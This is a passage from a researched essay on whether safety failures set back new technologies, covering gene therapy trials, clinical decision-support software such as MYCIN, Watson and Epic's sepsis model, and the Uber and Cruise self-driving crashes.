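Much of that fall came from late reporting. The review included trials the reviewers knew of by 31 January 2004, a month after the end of 2003. Outside the few countries with public records, they relied on personal contacts and published papers, which tend to lag. When the group updated its database in 2007, the figure for 1999 rose only from 113 to 116, but the figure for 2003 rose from 53 to 81, which reduced the drop between those years from 53% to 30%. The yearly figures in the 2004 review also add up to only 790, although the database held 918 trials. About one trial in seven is therefore missing, presumably because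 the reviewers couldn't date it.

Growth did stop, however. The 2007 update lists 95 new trials for 2004, 98 for 2005 and 97 for 2006. This plateau was about a sixth below the 1999 peak, though the 2006 figure may again be an undercount. *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017), which used a later version of the database, reports 117 trials in 1999 and 120 in 2008, then a dip from 2009 to 2012 and a new high of 163 in 2015. The boom came after that, as the database grew from 2,335 trials at the end of 2015 to 3,900 by March 2023, according to *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2023* (2024).

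The number of new trials took nine years to pass its 1999 peak, which may be one origin of the phrase "set back a decade". But the size of the setback depends heavily on whether 1999 is used as the baseline, because that year had far more new trials than the years before it. From 1995 to 1998 the average was 65 a year. The figures for 2000, 2001 and 2002 are all higher than that, even though they are undercounts, so there was no slump relative to the earlier average.

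Compared with continued growth, the field suffered a setback, but its size varies. The table extends a straight line through the early trial counts in the 2004 review and compares the years in which that line reaches 120 and 163 trials with the years in which the field did.

| Years used to draw the line | Line reaches 120 trials | Delay (actual year: 2008) | Line reaches 163 trials | Delay (actual year: 2015) |
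|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998 | 2005 | 3 years | 2011 | 4 years |
| 1989–1998 | 2003 | 5 years | 2008 | 7 years |
| 1989–1999 | 2002 | 6 years | 2006 | 9 years |

The estimated delay is three to nine years, so even the top of the range is just short of a decade. A straight line is a crude guess at what would have happened without Gelsinger's death. Synthetic control, which compares gene therapy with a weighted mix of other therapies, would be better if a close enough mix exists. Either method would also include delays from other causes after 1999, such as the leukaemias and, after 2008, the financial crisis.

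Most gene therapy trials were also far from producing an approved treatment. In January 2004, 84% of the 918 trials were at the earliest stages, and only 24 had reached the late stage that normally precedes approval. Most of the trials that never started would have been small safety studies, and many would have tested vectors that doctors no longer use, so it isn't obvious that patients lost much without them.

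### Was the field due for trouble anyway?

Experts had warned about the field's weaknesses before Gelsinger enrolled. In 1995 an NIH panel led by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky reviewed the agency's investment in gene therapy and concluded that "significant problems remain in all basic aspects" of it. The panel singled out the vectors and how little anyone understood about their interaction with the patient's body, an interaction that killed Gelsinger four years later.

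Funders might well have lost patience with gene therapy even if nobody had died, because its results were also poor. By 2004 it had produced a lasting and meaningful benefit only in severe immune deficiencies. About 30 trials in cystic fibrosis had achieved nothing comparable.

But the field had kept growing despite poor results. It started 66 trials in the year of the NIH panel's report and 113 in 1999, when it still had very little success. If weak results alone caused the plateau, it is unclear why they began to matter just as the scandal broke. It seems more likely that people had been much more enthusiastic than the evidence justified, and that the scandal made them look at the evidence.

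This is close to Wilson's view. He told Scientific American that the death was clearly a "precipitating event" but that "the field was just going to encounter a difficult time." He has an obvious reason to think so, because it makes his trial less responsible for what followed. But he doesn't use it as an excuse, and said in the same interview that he would not have run the trial if he had known what he had since learned. He blames the rush of the 1990s on scientists like himself, drawn in by a simple idea, and on charities, journalists and investors who didn't wait for results.

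Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist who later helped to develop the gene-editing tool CRISPR, remembers a much larger effect. She told Distillations that the death made the whole field "go away, mostly, for at least a decade", and that nobody wanted the words "gene therapy" in a grant application. Her account is good evidence that the term acquired a bad reputation, since she noticed it while working in another area. It is weaker evidence about the research itself, because nearly 100 new trials were still starting each year, and scientists who left the term out of their applications may have gone on to do the same experiments.

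The effect on investment is harder to trace. In August 2000, nearly a year after the death, Targeted Genetics of Seattle agreed to buy Genovo. Wilson was to receive shares then worth about $13.5 million, and the university shares worth about $1.4 million. So at least one firm still wanted to own gene therapy technology, even from the company at the centre of the scandal. Targeted Genetics' shares then plummeted, but technology and biotechnology shares in general had begun to collapse in March 2000, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to Gelsinger's death.

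### Other countries

If American regulators and lawyers caused the slump, other countries should have made faster progress. After the French leukaemias, American regulators temporarily halted trials that used retroviruses on blood stem cells, while British regulators allowed a very similar SCID-X1 trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London to continue. One of the ten children in that trial later also developed leukaemia.

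In October 2003, China became the first country to approve a gene therapy for sale. Gendicine, a treatment for head and neck cancer, uses an adenovirus, the kind of virus that killed Gelsinger, to carry a tumour-suppressing gene. The approval shows that his death didn't deter every regulator. We can infer less from it about what the rest of the world lost, because Chinese regulators accepted evidence that Western regulators would probably have found too weak.

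Yet the United States didn't fall behind in the recovery. It had 67% of the world's trials in both the 2004 count and the count to 2015, so it also ran about two-thirds of the trials added in between. Britain's share fell from 11% to 9%. The steady American share counts against the idea that American rules and lawsuits held the field back for years after 2003. It doesn't rule out the possibility that Gelsinger's death discouraged research equally in every country, since scientists everywhere had heard of it.

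### Did the pause lead to safer vectors?

Wilson's own career is the best evidence that the pause was useful. After January 2000 he could no longer run human trials, and he considered leaving science. Instead he set out to learn why Gelsinger's immune system had reacted as it did. His team concluded that an earlier infection with a similar virus had probably primed it, though nobody can prove this because no blood samples from before the treatment survive. Wilson then chose to work on AAVs, which were safe but inefficient, rather than try to make a more efficient virus safer. By 2009, with a grant from GlaxoSmithKline, his laboratory had found 120 new AAVs and sent them to 700 investigators.

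Some of this work reached patients. In 2019 the FDA approved Zolgensma for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that kills infants. The treatment uses an AAV that Wilson's laboratory isolated. But the first viral gene therapy approved in the United States for an inherited disease was Luxturna, a 2017 treatment for inherited blindness. It uses AAV2, which researchers already had in the 1990s, so it owed little to the new viruses.

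The leukaemias also had a mixed effect. Cherqui (2026), in *Small populations, big impact*, credits them with driving the development of "self-inactivating" vectors, which are less likely to switch on neighbouring genes. But the paper she cites for that design was published in 1998, four years before the first leukaemia, so the illnesses can't have led to its invention. They probably did persuade many more laboratories to use it.

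In both cases the benefit came from learning what had gone wrong. Wilson's change of direction required only his own trials to stop. A field-wide slowdown may even have delayed the new vectors, since researchers needed trials to find out how those vectors behaved in people.

The newer vectors could also be harmful at high doses. In 2018 Wilson warned that high doses of AAV had damaged the nerves and livers of animals. Several patients with a rare muscle disease later died of liver failure in a high-dose trial.

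Even approval did not guarantee use. Hanna and colleagues think that the European Union's first approval, of a treatment called Glybera in 2012, may have brought investors back. But its maker wanted about €1.1 million per patient, and French health authorities declined to recommend it. According to Cherqui, Orchard Therapeutics gave up selling an effective treatment for an immune deficiency because it could not make it profitable. By then the main obstacles to adoption were price and the small number of patients, and fear of another case like Gelsinger's explains neither outcome.

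### The deaths of 2025

By 2025 gene therapy had commercial products, so a failure could affect actual use. The clearest example is Elevidys, an AAV treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Two teenagers who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving it. In July 2025 the FDA asked the maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused at first and then agreed, but within about a week the FDA let it resume supplying patients who could still walk. In November the FDA restricted the drug to patients who can walk and added its most serious warning to the label.

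Sarepta's reported sales of Elevidys fell from $375 million in the first quarter of 2025 to about $131 million in the third. This was a large fall in use, partly because one group of patients could no longer get the drug, but Elevidys is only one product. Cherqui's list of recent approvals, published in October 2026, includes an AAV treatment for inherited deafness and a viral gene therapy for an immune deficiency. When Gelsinger died, the field had no successful products, so doubts about one trial easily spread to the whole field. In 2025, doctors and regulators could compare Elevidys with treatments that worked.

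Two children also died that year in Chinese gene-editing trials, but the public didn't learn of the deaths until the summer of 2026. The first was a six-year-old girl with a rare genetic disorder that affected her development but did not threaten her life. Borrell reports in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* that her parents put $860,000 towards a treatment designed for her alone. In March 2025, doctors at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai infused trillions of viruses into her spinal fluid, and she died seven days later. The researchers published their animal work in Nature in February 2026 without mentioning her. An investigation by Science and Retraction Watch revealed her death that July.

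The second was a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, who died in August 2025 in a trial run by a Shanghai company, HuidaGene Therapeutics. The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026) says that the company disclosed his death a year later, after a long investigation by the news site STAT. He was the last of four participants and had received a high dose of AAV. According to *又一名儿童死于基因编辑试验！半月内两起儿童基因编辑试验死亡事件曝光* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, the first boy in the trial had received a low dose and made only traces of the protein he needed, so the company raised the dose to about 100 trillion particles per kilogram. Its former chief executive, who left after failing to persuade the company to publish a full account, acknowledged that such doses were known to be dangerous.

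Both were *investigator-initiated trials*, which Chinese hospitals can approve without asking the national drug regulator. A third death, in another investigator-initiated trial of a therapy from RiboX Therapeutics, became public soon afterwards.

China tightened its rules on this kind of research before the exposures, so public anger over them could not have influenced the change. The government issued the new regulation in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026, nearly three months before the first report. It limits trials to top-tier hospitals, sets stricter manufacturing standards and increases penalties. Some officials may have already known about the deaths, so the deaths themselves could have influenced the rules.

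Publicity did change what happened to the people responsible. Before July 2026, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026), the hospital had paid a modest fine and the lead researcher, Zilong Qiu, had faced no public sanction. In November a Shanghai task force dismissed him and a colleague and barred them from government research projects for five years. According to 袁 and 龚's *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, the investigation found that the researchers had left negative results out of their paper, the hospital had reviewed the trial inadequately, and some staff had taken money and goods worth about 1.06 million yuan from the family. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) adds that the ethics committee had approved the trial without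 enough safety evidence. The city has begun inspecting similar research.

The reaction also spread to trials that had nothing to do with the deaths. In August two members of the US House of Representatives urged the FDA to look harder at clinical data from China. Caixin's *基因编辑患儿死亡事件引美方关注 两众议员提议加强中国临床试验数据审查* (2026) reports that doubts had by then reached Chinese trials that do need national approval. Commercial rivalry may have played a part, since a former FDA commissioner had already called China's lead in early-stage trials the biggest threat America faced in medicines. Xiao Xiao, co-founder of the Chinese gene therapy company Belief BioMed, fears that foreign drug companies and investors will now be more cautious. Four months is too short a time to see an effect on investment or the number of trials.

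Xiao also argues that research teams should tell the public about deaths so that others don't repeat their mistakes. The boy received his dose about five months after the girl died, and his doctors had no published account of her case. Such an account might not have saved him, since the company already had reason to know that the dose was dangerous. But secrecy also made the reaction broader. If the Shanghai team had reported the girl's death in April 2025, people would have heard about one fatal trial at one hospital. Instead, long after the two children had died, they heard within weeks about deaths in three teams' trials, and many blamed Chinese trials in general.

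## Clinical decision support: many failures and slow adoption

Clinical decision support spread far more slowly than its inventors expected, although it had no equivalent of Jesse Gelsinger's death. In 1971 a program in Leeds diagnosed patients more accurately than senior surgeons. More than twenty years later, *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Miller, 1994) reported that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use.

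### Good results and few users

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds wrote their program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain, which may mean appendicitis or nothing serious. A doctor filled in a form about the patient's symptoms, and the program used Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating probabilities as evidence comes in, to calculate how likely each of seven conditions was. Hasman notes in a commentary on the project that the program's probabilities came from data on real patients rather than from rules written by experts.

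The team tested the program on 304 patients without showing the results to the doctors treating them. Its first-choice diagnosis was right for 91.8% of patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each one. The program correctly classified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior doctors correctly classified 75.

A much larger trial at eight British hospitals also went well. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared 4,075 patients from before the program arrived with 12,662 from afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis 45.6% of the time before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. The computer cost only £2,500, and 94% of the doctors who answered a survey wanted the system to be more widely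 available.

Much of the improvement came from the paper forms, which alone raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%. Adding computers raised it to 64.8%. The forms probably made inexperienced doctors ask the right questions. The program itself was right in only about 70% of cases, which Adams and colleagues found understandable because junior doctors had examined the patients.

In 1987 seven health districts in north-west England tried the program. After a year only two still used it routinely, Clyma and Lancaster reported in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993). From interviews, they identified three main problems: senior doctors had not supported the program, junior doctors viewed it negatively, and there was too little clerical help.

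The districts that gave up may not have lost much. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the doctors in 65%. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. The 1971 figure came from the program's home hospital and relied on data collected by fairly experienced doctors, and other hospitals could not count on either advantage.

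MYCIN, a rule-based program that researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics by chaining together many if–then statements supplied by experts. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program's prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases with those of five Stanford specialists and three less senior people. Eight outside experts rated the prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them. They found 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the specialists and 57.5% for the treatment the patients had actually received. But each prescriber got only 80 ratings, of which 52 were "acceptable" for MYCIN and 50 for the best specialist. MYCIN was about as good as a specialist on these cases, which was still impressive.

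No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. Doctors never had the chance to reject it, because its developers decided against a clinical trial. The developers explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they expected doctors to find the program unacceptable.

### The reasons people gave at the time

MYCIN's developers thought most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. To get advice, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log in and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The developers had also lost two of their medical experts, struggled to get funding, and become more interested in building a better system.

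INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program that covered all of internal medicine, was slower still. Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that one case took 60 to 90 minutes, partly because the user had to translate it into a vocabulary of 5,000 findings. The program followed what its developers later called the "Greek oracle" model, in which a doctor enters everything known about a patient and waits for a diagnosis. Two of the developers, Miller and Masarie (1990), partly blamed this ambitious design for the lack of acceptance in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*. Few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard, and most want help with a particular question. INTERNIST-1's successor, QMR, answered such questions in seconds or minutes.

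MYCIN's developers drew a similar lesson. Their next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors manage chemotherapy. Using it took five to seven minutes and replaced filling in a form by hand. Stanford's cancer clinic began using it on a limited scale in 1981.

Liability was also a concern, but neither MYCIN's developers nor Clyma and Lancaster name it among the main reasons a program went unused. Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the questions they had left open, and lawyers debated during the 1980s who would be responsible if a doctor followed bad advice from a computer.

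The programs also had serious medical weaknesses. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, wrote that few programs, if any, were advising doctors in practice. Rules interfered with one another as their number grew. Programs that matched patients to descriptions of diseases worked poorly when a disease took an unusual form, changed over time or interacted with another. Simple tools did better; programs already interpreted lung-function tests, for example, and Miller noted in 1994 that such modest diagnostic systems were common.

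The trials showed a similar division. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999) cites a review of 68 trials of decision support. Software that advised on treatment or prevention improved doctors' practice in 33 of 45 trials, but software that helped with diagnosis did so in only one of five. So doctors had good reasons not to use the most ambitious programs. Algorithm aversion may have added to their reluctance, but if that aversion comes from seeing a program make mistakes, it can't explain much, because most doctors never used these programs.

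### The revolt at Cedars-Sinai

By the early 2000s, American campaigners for safer hospitals had put their hopes in computerised ordering. Doctors order drugs and tests on a computer, and the software, which is mostly rule-based, warns them about allergies, wrong doses or dangerous combinations.

Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, the largest private hospital in the western United States, introduced such a system in late 2002. It suspended the system in January 2003 after doctors complained that it endangered patients and created too much work, according to Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003). The project had cost $34 million and lasted three months, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *When designing EMRs, don't leave docs out of the loop*. The Hospitalist describes a "full-blown staff rebellion" and lists poor training and intrusive questions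 from the software among the proposed explanations.

Other hospitals heard about the withdrawal, which Metzger and Fortin (June 2003) described in *Computerized Physician Order Entry In Community Hospitals* as well publicised within the industry. Cedars-Sinai itself was set back at least three years, since an official quoted in California Healthline's *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006* ruled out an earlier return.

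It is much harder to show that the revolt delayed other hospitals. Very few had a working system to begin with, and those without one mostly cited the cost. In 2004, less than 1% of private hospitals fully met a standard set by the Leapfrog Group, an organisation of large employers, according to California Healthline's *Few Hospitals Installing Computerized Order Entry Systems*. The standard required 75% of a hospital's doctors to order electronically. An average-sized hospital could expect to pay $7.9 million for a system and $1.34 million a year to run it. Hospitals said they could not afford this without subsidies.

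In March 2005 the Journal of the American Medical Association published a study of a large teaching hospital that found 22 ways an ordering system could make medication errors more likely, as *Doctors' Journal Says Computing Is No Panacea* (2005) reported. The study identified risks but did not count deaths.

### Three children's hospitals

That December, Yong Han and colleagues (2005) published a study that did count deaths, among children transferred from other hospitals to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh for specialised care. They compared the 13 months before the hospital installed a commercial ordering system, in October 2002, with the five months after. Mortality more than doubled, and the difference remained after they adjusted for how ill the children were. Of the 548 children who arrived after the change, 36 died, compared with about 15 who would have died at the earlier rate.

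Mark Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) then compared the 13 months before the change with the 13 months after it in the intensive care unit at Seattle's children's hospital. Christopher Longhurst and colleagues (2010) studied all patients at Stanford's Lucile Packard Children's Hospital over more than eight years.

| Hospital | Patients studied | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Children transferred in | 39 of 1,394 (2.80%) | 36 of 548 (6.57%) |
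| Seattle | Children in intensive care | 52 of 1,232 (4.22%) | 45 of 1,301 (3.46%) |
| Stanford | All patients | – | Adjusted rate 20% lower |

The fall in Seattle could easily be due to chance. The fall at Stanford was barely statistically significant, with a plausible range of about 1% to 40%.

All three hospitals bought their systems from the same company, Cerner, so the product alone can't explain the difference. The way Pittsburgh introduced it probably explains much of it. The hospital switched over in six days. Staff used to prepare drugs and order tests while a sick child was still on the way, but with the new system they couldn't enter orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Nurses and doctors spent time at computers that they would have spent at the bedside. The hospital also moved drugs from the intensive care unit to a central pharmacy around the same time, which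 would have caused delays with or without the software.

Some of the difference may also come from the method. All three studies compared deaths before and after the system was installed, without a comparison hospital. In Pittsburgh, the "before" period covered a full year, but the "after" period ran only from late October to March, when children get more serious infections. At Stanford, other improvements in care over the same years could have saved some of the lives. A badly planned installation can probably kill patients, but the studies don't show whether ordering systems in general raise or lower the death rate.

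Other hospitals reacted much as the observer in the earlier example would if she learned that a fault belonged to one firm. Stanford installed its system in 2007, two years after Han's paper. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) describes how Stanford's managers drew on the experience of children's hospitals that had already installed such systems, including Pittsburgh. Most of these hospitals were Cerner customers. Han's report of children's deaths did not stop Stanford from buying Cerner's product, and it may have helped the staff install it safely.

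### What the subsidies did

In February 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to use electronic health records. Payments began in 2011. To qualify, a hospital had to switch on at least one decision-support rule and have its doctors enter some of their drug orders electronically. From 2015 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, reduced its payments to hospitals that had not complied.

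The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology tracked how many general hospitals had at least a basic electronic record, which it defines as including electronic ordering of drugs.

| Year | Hospitals with a basic electronic record |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.4% |
| 2010 | 15.6% |
| 2012 | 44.4% |
| 2014 | 75.5% |
| 2015 | 83.8% |

Between 2008 and 2010 the share rose by about three points a year. At that pace it would have reached 31% in 2015 and 84% only in 2032. Adoption often speeds up by itself once a technology is established, so comparing actual adoption with this projection probably overstates the effect of the subsidies.

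Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha (2017) made a better comparison, between hospitals eligible for the subsidies and those the law did not cover, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. The yearly gain in adoption rose from 3.2 percentage points before the subsidies to 14.2 after among eligible hospitals, and from 0.1 to 3.3 among ineligible ones. The difference between these increases suggests that the subsidies added about eight points a year. The two groups do different work, so their adoption might have followed different trends even without the subsidies, but the gap is large.

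Money mattered more than reputation here. The subsidies didn't undo the failures at Cedars-Sinai and Pittsburgh, and doctors kept complaining about the same kinds of product, yet most hospitals had a system within five years of the first payment. Hospitals had also said before 2009 that cost was what stopped them. The failures may still have had some effect that the subsidies were big enough to overcome, since a hospital that expected its doctors to revolt would have needed more money to take the risk. Measuring that effect would require comparing hospitals that knew about the failures with hospitals that didn't, and there can't have been many that didn't know in 2009.

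The figures also count installed systems, whether or not doctors found them useful. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug-safety alerts and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Many alerts were trivial, so ignoring them was often sensible. A hospital may therefore have decision support switched on in every ward and still get little from it.

### Watson for Oncology

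IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by winning the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM soon promised that it would help treat cancer. Watson had two well-known failures, which people often treat as one.

One was a project with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which tried to build a Watson-based adviser, at first for leukaemia. By the time a University of Texas audit of the project became public in early 2017, the centre had spent $62 million without using the adviser in routine care. The adviser did not work with the centre's new records system. The auditors examined contracts and spending, and said they had not judged whether the software gave good advice.

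The other was Watson for Oncology, the product IBM sold to hospitals around the world. Many of the examples it learned from were invented patients for whom doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had chosen treatments. It therefore learned which treatments doctors at one hospital preferred rather than which ones keep patients alive. In 2018 STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one case, a patient was already bleeding and the software suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The patient was invented, and nobody has traced a real death to Watson.

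Doctors in Bangalore had earlier compared Watson's advice with their own for 638 patients with breast cancer and found that it matched in 93% of cases. This reassured some buyers, but it also meant that those doctors rarely learned anything new from Watson. Hospitals have little reason to pay for a product whose advice mostly matches their doctors' own and is sometimes dangerously wrong. IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business in 2022.

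The bad publicity did not visibly slow other medical AI. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the FDA authorised six AI-enabled medical devices in 2015 and 223 in 2023. Most help to read scans, a task quite different from choosing cancer drugs. They may have been unaffected for that reason, or because each maker had to show the regulator some evidence. Products more like Watson may have suffered without this showing in the totals.

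### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells more electronic health record systems to American hospitals than any other company. It also offered them a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic trained it on data from about 405,000 patient stays at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, though almost nobody outside the company had published a test of it.

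Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 67% of them at the alert level the hospital used. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, but only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. An early warning is supposed to help patients whose sepsis doctors would otherwise be slow to treat, and the model flagged just 183 patients whom doctors had failed to treat promptly.

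A common overall measure of a model's performance is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Random scores would get 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63. Part of the gap came from different definitions of when sepsis begins. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent performance came from cases where a doctor already suspected an infection. Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 it released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

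The model failed in much the same way as the Leeds program did in Scotland. Both did well on data from their developers and worse elsewhere. In the 1980s a hospital had to seek out such a program, and most didn't. By 2021, partly because of the subsidies, Epic's records system was already in place, and a hospital could simply turn the model on.

### Use and testing since then

Use of predictive models continued to grow after the Michigan study. In federal surveys, 66% of hospitals reported using predictive AI in their records systems in 2023 and 71% in 2024. The 2024 figure was about 90% among customers of Epic, the leading records company, and about 50% among other hospitals. Epic's customers would probably have held back if the sepsis model had badly damaged their trust in the company. They are often large hospitals with money to spend, so the comparison doesn't prove that the failure had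 no effect, but any effect must have been fairly small compared with the convenience of a built-in tool.

Doctors have also taken up AI themselves. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of physicians who said they used AI in their work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. Much of this use is for notes and paperwork, which isn't decision support. Consumer chatbots have also caused harm, but to the public rather than to these doctors' patients.

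Researchers are still testing programs on MYCIN's task. In *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists*, a 2026 study from Lima, doctors chose antibiotics for urinary infections. They agreed with the software's first recommendation about half the time. Where they disagreed, a panel that did not know the source of each choice usually preferred the software's. The study calls for trials in real practice, which Yu and colleagues also called for in 1979.

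American regulation of decision support has both tightened and loosened. A 2016 law exempts the software from the FDA's rules for medical devices if doctors can review the basis of its advice for themselves. In September 2022, the FDA issued guidance that interpreted the exemption narrowly and listed software that predicts sepsis as an example of a device. It loosened the guidance in January 2026. Among other changes, it said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption. Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required health records companies to tell hospitals how they developed and tested their predictive models, including whether anyone tested them on outside data. This requirement addresses the complaint about Epic almost exactly,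 but the government proposed dropping the requirement in December 2025.

The most likely lasting effect of the Epic study is that hospitals test predictive models more. In a 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked them for bias (Nong et al., 2025). Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to run these checks, and many poorer hospitals evidently use models that nobody has tested on their patients. There is no similar survey from before 2021, so we can't tell how much of the checking the Epic study prompted.

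## Self-driving cars after the Uber and Cruise crashes

A driver-assistance system steers the car and controls its speed while a person watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise work this way. These systems are Level 2 on the scale engineers use, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). A driverless car needs nobody at the wheel. Waymo's taxis, which drive themselves only in certain areas and conditions, are Level 4.

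The software in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was meant to do all the driving on routes Uber had mapped. It was unfinished, so Uber paid an operator to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. Cruise's taxis in 2023 carried passengers but no operator.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the Uber car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

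According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and finally labelled her a bicycle. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane.

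Uber's software predicted the collision only 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second after predicting a collision, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning during that second. By the end of it, the car could no longer stop in time, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently.

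Uber's modified Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, but that system switched off whenever Uber's software controlled the car, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its braking system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

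The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. She could have seen Herzberg in time, since a police officer who later drove the same car towards the spot at night could see a stand-in from 637 feet away. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for making it likely. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. It had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it switched to one to run more cars. It rarely checked on operators through the camera in the car, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

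Most of these faults were Uber's own, so the crash was fairly weak evidence against other companies. But people who watch a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Every company that relied on safety drivers faced this risk.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side collision (Fortune, 2024), and the taxi pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan driver fled.

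The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise told people after the crash, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. Executives spent the night trying to correct news stories that blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan. They showed journalists a video that ended before the taxi hit the woman. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the taxi had dragged her. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise planned to play a full video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably spoiled the video in three of the meetings, where nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

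Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, also left out the dragging. The company sent the agency the full video the same day but did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone set out to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. But in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving the agency a false record to influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

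California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the main grounds were that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. It stopped driverless operations across the country on 26 October, its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December.

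Cruise's fines were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that investors had put into the company since 2016 (Rivard, 2024, *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*). Cruise paid $500,000 to settle the criminal charge, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

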